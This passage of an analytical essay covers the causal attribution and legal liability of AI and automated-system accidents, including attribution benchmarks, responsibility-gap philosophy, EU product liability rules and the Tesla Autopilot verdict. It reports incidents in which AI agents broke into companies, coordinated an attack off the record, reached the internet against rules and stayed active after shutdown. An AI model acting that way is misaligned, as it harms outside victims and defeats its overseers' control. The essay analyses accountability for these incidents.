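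Real accidents are also harder for Audita to analyze. It needs to record every channel through which the agents influence one another. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but didn't assign any wrongly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a software store that OpenAI had not intended as a channel. Audita also needs an outcome that happens at a definite moment, so it can't handle harm that builds up gradually. The calculation took about a minute with 14 possible causes, and the time roughly doubles with each one added. At that rate, 30 causes would take about 47 days, and about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack.

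### Finding the agent that caused a group's failure

Who&When, a public benchmark, contains 184 logs of real failures by groups of agents, labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to Du and Chen, the best methods in the original study identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. In their own tests with Qwen2.5-72B, three prompting methods identified the agent in 41–51% of cases and the step in 26–34%. Audita did no better, at 41% and 32%, using only the text of the logs because nobody can rerun them. Its advantage on CulpaBench evidently came from the reruns and the signed messages.

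The labels are part of the problem. In 58.7% of the logs, an agent whose job was to check or direct the others stayed silent during the decisive error, but the label assigns the error to a different agent. A method that names the silent agent scores zero, even though many investigators would accept that answer.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites the further weakness that always naming the last step scores 67–96% on some existing tests. Its own test uses no labels. A model reads the record of a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues from that step five times with the replacement and five times with its original action, and the score is the difference between the two success rates. Without that comparison, a model would get credit for recoveries that the agent would have made anyway.

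Canale and Soulis tried this on 62 failures by agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Canale and Soulis also tested five models at stepping in during a run, and the worst of these was one of the better models at diagnosing finished runs, so skill at explaining failures may not carry over to preventing them.

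This is a fairer test than agreement with a label, but it measures something narrower than finding the cause, because a correction at step 50 can fix a run that went wrong at step 10. The benchmark also tests only single agents, so it doesn't show how well a model could identify which agent in a group caused a failure.

### The case against naming causes

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that investigators looking for a root cause tend to stop at a convenient part or person. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which operators, software, managers and regulators are all meant to keep a process within safe limits. In her view, an inquiry should explain why their controls were inadequate.

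Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, goes further and holds that many accidents come from ordinary variations in everyday work that happen to combine badly. People make the same adjustments and shortcuts on days when everything goes well, so investigators learn little by calling one of them the cause. He also warns that investigators tend to find the kind of cause they look for. Both researchers have turned their views into methods of analysis. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists these among four methods that safety researchers have used widely since 2000.

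The valve accident shows the appeal of their approach. A degree of 1/2 for each controller doesn't help anyone run the plant. Leveson would ask why two programs could command one valve with nothing to settle conflicts between them, and whether the people who installed the second knew about the first. Halpern's definition can also account for the missing safeguard. If a program to settle conflicts would have kept the valve open, its absence is a but-for cause with a degree of 1. But the investigator has to think of including that program as a variable, and the mathematics doesn't show which variables to include.

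Leveson's method doesn't avoid the problem of opacity either. It requires investigators to establish what each controller took the state of the process to be, and why its action seemed right at the time. They can ask a human operator, but for a learned model they have to rely on reruns and internal representations. For Mythos 5, these have left it unclear what the model took its targets to be. The method does direct investigators to questions they can answer without examining the model's internals, such as why the test environment had an internet connection.

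Leveson and Hollnagel are right that naming a single cause often hides more useful findings. The Tempe inquiry named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision of operators as a contributing factor, although the but-for test doesn't support that ranking. But explaining an accident by inadequate controls still relies on but-for reasoning, because an inadequate control helps explain the accident only if a better one would have made a difference.

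Courts and victims also need a narrower answer. A court has to decide whether one defendant's conduct made a difference to one person's injury, whatever else was wrong with the system. An injured cyclist may reasonably want to know whether a properly working car would have stopped. An accurate account that attributes the accident to five organisations can still let each of them blame the other four.

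An inquiry can explain why the controls were inadequate and also state, for each factor that matters to someone, what would probably have happened without it, naming the alternative used for comparison. For the car that hit the cyclist, it could report that the original version hits the cyclist in 90% of reruns and the repaired version in about 5%, and that a careful human driver would probably have hit the cyclist too.

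## Assigning responsibility

An inquiry's finding that a repaired model would have avoided the cyclist doesn't settle whether anyone should compensate her, apologise to her or face prosecution. Blame usually requires that a person knew or should have known what might happen and could have acted differently, while a duty to pay compensation can require less. Both are harder to assign, blame especially, when nobody can explain why the model acted as it did.

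### Matthias's responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among suitable actions.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is.
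3. Some machines keep learning after release, so their behaviour also depends on what they meet in use.
4. The maker therefore can't predict or prevent a particular action. The user can't either, and often can't supervise the machine because it works too fast or has better information.
5. For a growing class of harms, then, nobody has enough control for blame to be fair.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own parameters since installation. The lift learns by trial and error, so better programming could not remove every mistake. Matthias thinks that society can't do without such machines, and that morals and law must therefore find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

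The third premise fits BCOOLER, which its engineers retrained every day, better than it fits most language models, whose parameters normally stay fixed during use. But developers can't reliably predict what a fixed model will do either, so the argument doesn't depend on models learning after release.

The fourth premise is weaker. A manufacturer that can't predict which lift will strand which passenger may still know how often passengers get stranded. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but people routinely hold drug companies responsible for side effects at known rates, without expecting anyone to predict which patient will fall ill. In another footnote, he accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. This concession is broad, because most complaints about Uber or OpenAI concern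 the decision to run a system under certain conditions rather than a particular output.

### Four gaps, or none?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several problems.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
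| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own reasons | A doctor who can't tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis with the help of software |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's model |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their duty and are able to do it | Engineers who consider only the technical benefits |

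They point out that large organisations produced culpability gaps long before learned models did, because many people each contribute a little to a bad result. The opacity of learned models makes this worse by giving more of those people a genuine excuse. People with an excuse have less reason to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

The four gaps need different remedies. A good explanation of a diagnostic network would help the doctor answer her patient, but it would not make an indifferent engineer care about safety. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise anyone who offers a single technical or legal fix. They propose meaningful human control, which means designing the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons and abilities. Their proposal is an outline, and a court would find it hard to apply.

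Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that machines create no responsibility gap. John Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace responsibility for a machine's action to a human, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine can't appropriately be blamed either, then nobody is to blame, just as nobody is to blame for a lightning strike, and it is a mistake to demand a culprit.

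This argument seems right about blame in the abstract, but is less helpful after an accident. Such an accident differs from a lightning strike because a company chose to put the machine on the road and earned money from it. The injured person has medical bills, and may reasonably ask the company to pay them even if none of its employees deserves blame. Tigard also regards responsibility as a flexible practice that could extend to some machines, but a machine has no money to pay those bills, and criticising it deters nobody.

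*Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that gaps in knowledge and control are routine among humans, who hold one another responsible anyway. It adds that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible, a justification it finds missing from his account. On this view, a developer who says nobody could have known should expect to be told that finding out is part of the job. Danaher defends some responsibility gaps because he thinks that when every option wrongs somebody, handing the choice to a machine can spare people a heavy burden.

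### Blaming the nearest human

People can also put too much blame for an accident on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who serves as a moral crumple zone takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged the level. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the filters that started the accident.

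Elish opens with the Tempe crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame, since she was watching a television show when her job was to watch the road. But she didn't choose to work alone, and she didn't switch off Volvo's emergency brake or delay the software's braking.

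The same pattern may appear in offices that use AI agents. Wharton researchers asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should answer for a serious mistake by an AI system. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter named the employee using the tool, another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team. Only about 10% named the company that sold the AI. The question may have led respondents to think about discipline inside their own firms, so the answers don't show how they would divide the cost of a lawsuit.

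To tell a crumple zone from a real operator failure, an investigator can ask what an attentive person could have done with the same displays and time. An operator who gets an alert 0.2 seconds before an impact has almost no control, regardless of her contractual duties.

### Tracing responsibility through human choices

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) argues that opacity hides less than it seems to, because people make choices at every stage of a model's life cycle. He divides these choices into five layers.

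| Layer | What people choose | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | The error measure or reward that training optimises | Developer, investors |
| 1. Training | Data, network structure, corrections | Developer |
| 2. Deployment | Audience, standing instructions, safeguards | Company offering the product |
| 3. Use | Instructions to the system | User |
| 4. Care after release | Whether to watch for harm and act on it | Operator, user |

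At each layer, Hilbert asks three questions that courts already ask: whether the choice was the party's own, whether that choice caused foreseeable harm, and what share of the responsibility the party therefore bears. A party is more culpable the more specifically it intended the result.

He explains foreseeability with a die. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row causes some damage. The chance that one person's five rolls of a fair die all match is

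$$6 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{1296} \approx 0.08\%$$

(Hilbert's figure of 0.01% is the chance for one particular number.) If 10,000 people each roll five times, the chance that at least one of them gets a streak is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1296}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 99.96\%$$

The maker can't predict who will roll the streak, but can be almost sure that somebody will. Similarly, a developer can foresee a category of harm without foreseeing any particular output. This is a good answer to Matthias, whose fourth premise considers only individual outputs.

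The layers also help sort the evidence on Mythos 5. At layer 1, Anthropic left out tasks designed to teach the model limits. At layer 2, somebody gave a test environment an internet connection it should not have had. The layer 2 choice is much easier to judge, because cutting the connection would have prevented the break-ins regardless of what was happening inside the model. The layer 1 choice is harder to judge. A version trained with more of those tasks reasoned better, which suggests that a better design was available, but Anthropic did not measure how often that version broke into companies.

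Human choices lie behind every product, though, including those made with great care, so finding them behind an accident is only a first step. Identifying the layers also doesn't determine each one's share of responsibility. Hilbert admits that it is difficult to prove each company's contribution when one supplies data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth sells it. He also discloses that he has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social-media algorithms and AI.

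### "Rogue" agents and the decisions of managers

The same emphasis on human choices appears in a criticism of the inquiries into the Hugging Face attack. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that words such as "rogue" present the results of management decisions as the acts of an independent machine. Investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved risk building the company's defence for it. They would begin with what OpenAI knew and when:

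- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules, but didn't shut it down.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff advised that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, another alert revealed an administrator-level breach of the shared software store. OpenAI applied partial fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July.
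- On 20 July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had taken part in the attack. It shut down the research models on 23 July and found a last active copy on 29 July.

The timeline wrongly lists the agents' 70,000 messages under the June alert. METR's count starts on the night of 8 July, so the June warning was less dramatic than the timeline makes it appear. The July warning is still damaging to OpenAI, which restarted the tests two days after learning of a serious breach.

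For a claim of carelessness, these dates matter more than any explanation of why the agents acted as they did. Someone who ignores repeated warnings can't easily argue that the harm was unforeseeable, whatever the mechanism. But studying the model can also help a claimant. If a developer's own tests revealed a tendency to break limits, those tests are evidence that the developer had notice. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 described such a tendency in June, and a claimant could quote it. Knowing why agents joined the attack would also help to show what OpenAI should have changed in training.

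According to Nguyen and colleagues, by early November 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a US Senate subcommittee were looking into the incident. The attorneys general of Alabama, California, Florida and Montana were conducting separate inquiries, and a group of states was conducting a joint one. These are inquiries, not findings of liability. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that courts have not fully tested how existing law applies, especially where intent and knowledge are hard to prove.

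How hard it is to assign responsibility depends on the law. The main federal statute against hacking covers intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not intend the break-in. A prosecutor would have to attribute the agents' purposes to the company or show that employees knew enough. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. It can act against a practice as unfair if the practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

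### Negligence and defective products

An injured person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused foreseeable harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote the test for reasonable care as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < PL$$

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a second operator in a test car costs $60,000 a year and prevents a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. PL is then $100,000, so a company that saved the salary was negligent.

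This calculation doesn't require an explanation of the network, because a failure rate from road tests is enough to estimate P. Opacity becomes a problem when the precaution the developer failed to take was a change to the model itself. The claimant then has to say which data or reward the developer should have changed, and prove that the change would have prevented her injury. She seldom has access to the parameters, and almost never has the money to retrain a large model.

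Under product liability, a claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the maker was careless. American law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. Manufacturing defects, where one item differs from the maker's design, are rare in learned models because copies of a file are identical, so most disputes concern design and warnings.

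Courts in many states call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have been safer. This restores much of the negligence test, so the claimant again has to describe a better network. Courts elsewhere can ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which a jury can judge from what the product did. The law has also been unclear on whether software is a product. Hilbert cites a decision that treated an entire chatbot as a product, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide.

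### The European rules on proof

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) settles that question by counting software as a product. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judging this must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm it causes. Matthias's lift manufacturer therefore could not escape liability by pointing out that the lift had changed its own parameters, at least if someone was hurt.

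The provisions on evidence matter most for opaque models. Suppose an end-to-end driving network hits a cyclist, and she sues the manufacturer.

Under Article 9, she must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present this evidence in an understandable form, since most claimants could not make sense of a file containing billions of parameters.

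Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the cyclist but lets her rely on presumptions. The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during normal or foreseeable use.

If she has established a defect, and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury.

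Another presumption deals with opacity, as when the manufacturer discloses everything and her expert still can't tell why the network failed to brake. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely. The preamble's example is a causal link that she could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. She has to argue that the difficulty exists, but doesn't have to prove it. To show that the defect or causal link is likely, she could use reruns in which the car usually hits the cyclist, or reports of similar crashes.

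The manufacturer can rebut every presumption. It might show that the cyclist appeared too late for any car to stop, or that somebody had tampered with the brakes. Neither argument requires explaining the network. The manufacturer could also try to use the model's record on the road to show that it was as safe as people were entitled to expect. But a low average crash rate would be weak evidence if the model nearly always failed in the cyclist's situation.

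The manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence should fail where an ordinary behavioural test would have revealed the fault, even if the company argues that no one can find faults in a large network, because discovering a defect doesn't require explaining it. Countries may keep existing rules that deny this defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 directive.

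Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of the break-in. Claims can cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and loss of private data. Article 9 requires a company to disclose only evidence it has, so a manufacturer that never kept the sensor data can't be made to produce them. The court can presume a defect if the product couldn't keep logs that another law required, but the AI Act's logging duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

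A directive binds companies only through national statutes, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person can't sue a company under the directive itself, and judges can only interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. The 1985 rules still govern a car sold in November 2026, even if it crashes in 2030. However, a substantial software change before the crash might make the car count as a new product.

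The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies harmed by another firm's AI agent, and people who suffer only financial loss, therefore still depend on contracts and on negligence rules that differ between countries.

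### Benavides v. Tesla

An American case shows what a jury can decide without an explanation of the network's behavior. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

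McGee settled with the victims separately. Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami, arguing that Autopilot's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. They said Tesla let drivers use the system on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive, and advertised it in a way that encouraged too much trust. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. It also said no car available in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

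The two sides also fought over the car's data. Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a record of it to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs it could not find this record. In 2024, the plaintiffs' experts recovered data from the car's computer, including proof of the upload, and Tesla then located the file. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected hazards ahead but had not warned McGee to take over. Tesla's lawyers denied hiding anything and described the company's handling of the data as clumsy.

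In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla had to pay only its share, about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

The jurors could judge where Tesla allowed Autopilot to operate, how it monitored drivers and what it told buyers without knowing how the system's networks represented a parked car. The recovered data helped because they showed what the car had detected, much as the log did in Tempe. The percentages are judgments about fault, not measurements of cause. If either an attentive driver or a better system would have prevented the crash, both failures were but-for causes. The verdict didn't turn McGee into a moral crumple zone, since he had ample control over the car and the jury still held the manufacturer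 partly responsible.

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. They want the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply Florida's limit on punitive damages, which is three times the compensation. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million. If it counted the whole compensation award, the limit would be about $387 million and would not reduce them.

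The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness and not a defect caused the collision (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Florida's legislature could change the rules for later cases. A bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

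### Strict liability or fault?

Under strict liability in the full sense, a company pays for the harm its system causes even if the system had no defect and everyone took care. The law already treats keepers of wild animals this way. To see how the choice of rule affects a developer, suppose a company faces a 5% chance each year of an accident costing $100 million. A precaution costing $2 million a year would cut the chance to 2%. This would prevent $3 million of expected harm a year, so the precaution is worth taking.

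| Rule | Expected yearly cost without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, and victims can always prove it | $5 million | $2 million |
| Fault, and victims can prove it 30% of the time | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| Strict liability | $5 million | $4 million |

The second row is the only one in which the company saves money by skipping the precaution, because opacity protects it there. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to consider how widely to use the system, since the company pays even for accidents that sensible precautions don't prevent.

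The rules also affect whether a developer tries to understand its model. Under a fault rule, an internal study that identifies a danger can become the claimant's best evidence. If such studies raised the chance of proving fault from 30% to 80%, a careless company's expected cost would rise from $1.5 million to $4 million, so its lawyers might prefer that the research not be done. A careful company has reason to do the research, because it can use the studies to defend itself.

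Strict liability removes a company's reason to stay ignorant, since the company pays whatever it knew. But it rewards interpretability research only when the research prevents accidents more cheaply than an alternative such as an independent emergency brake. The European presumptions add a direct reason to be able to explain a model, because a company that can't show what happened may lose its case. But good logs and reruns will often be enough to rebut the presumptions, so the directive probably encourages record-keeping more than research into the network.

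The usual objection to wider liability is that it discourages useful products. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the Eleventh Circuit that the Tesla verdict could stifle innovation (Kang 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers, which has money at stake just as the business groups do, replied that liability encourages companies to make better and safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

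The objection would be serious if operators of driverless cars had to pay for every injury while human drivers paid only when at fault, because the rule might favour the more dangerous option. Waymo's own figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. If the crashes cost the same on average, Waymo would pay more than the human drivers only if the human drivers were at fault in fewer than 18% (185/1,025) of their crashes. That seems unlikely, so strict liability need not put a much safer fleet at a disadvantage, though it could do so to a fleet only slightly safer than human drivers.

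Strict liability doesn't remove the need to prove causation. Causation is usually simple to prove when a car hits someone, but not when a patient falls ill after following a chatbot's advice. Hilbert suggests borrowing from compensation funds that tolerate such uncertainty. The American vaccine fund makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government hasn't concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

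Britain has a simpler arrangement for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates people hurt by an insured automated vehicle that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The injured person doesn't have to wait for two companies and their experts to resolve a dispute about the software.

This seems the best approach for injuries to people who never chose to use the system. They can't inspect it or negotiate over its risks, and the company that runs it can insure against those risks. The approach would also suit break-ins by agents, because those victims didn't choose to use the system either, although insurers would need far better figures on how often break-ins happen.

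However, payment alone would leave the culpability gap open, and a rich company might treat it as a running cost. Punitive damages, fines and prosecutions should therefore still depend on fault. For these, evidence about managers will usually be better than evidence about the model, because investigators don't need to interpret a network to ask why a company restarted a test two days after an alarm.
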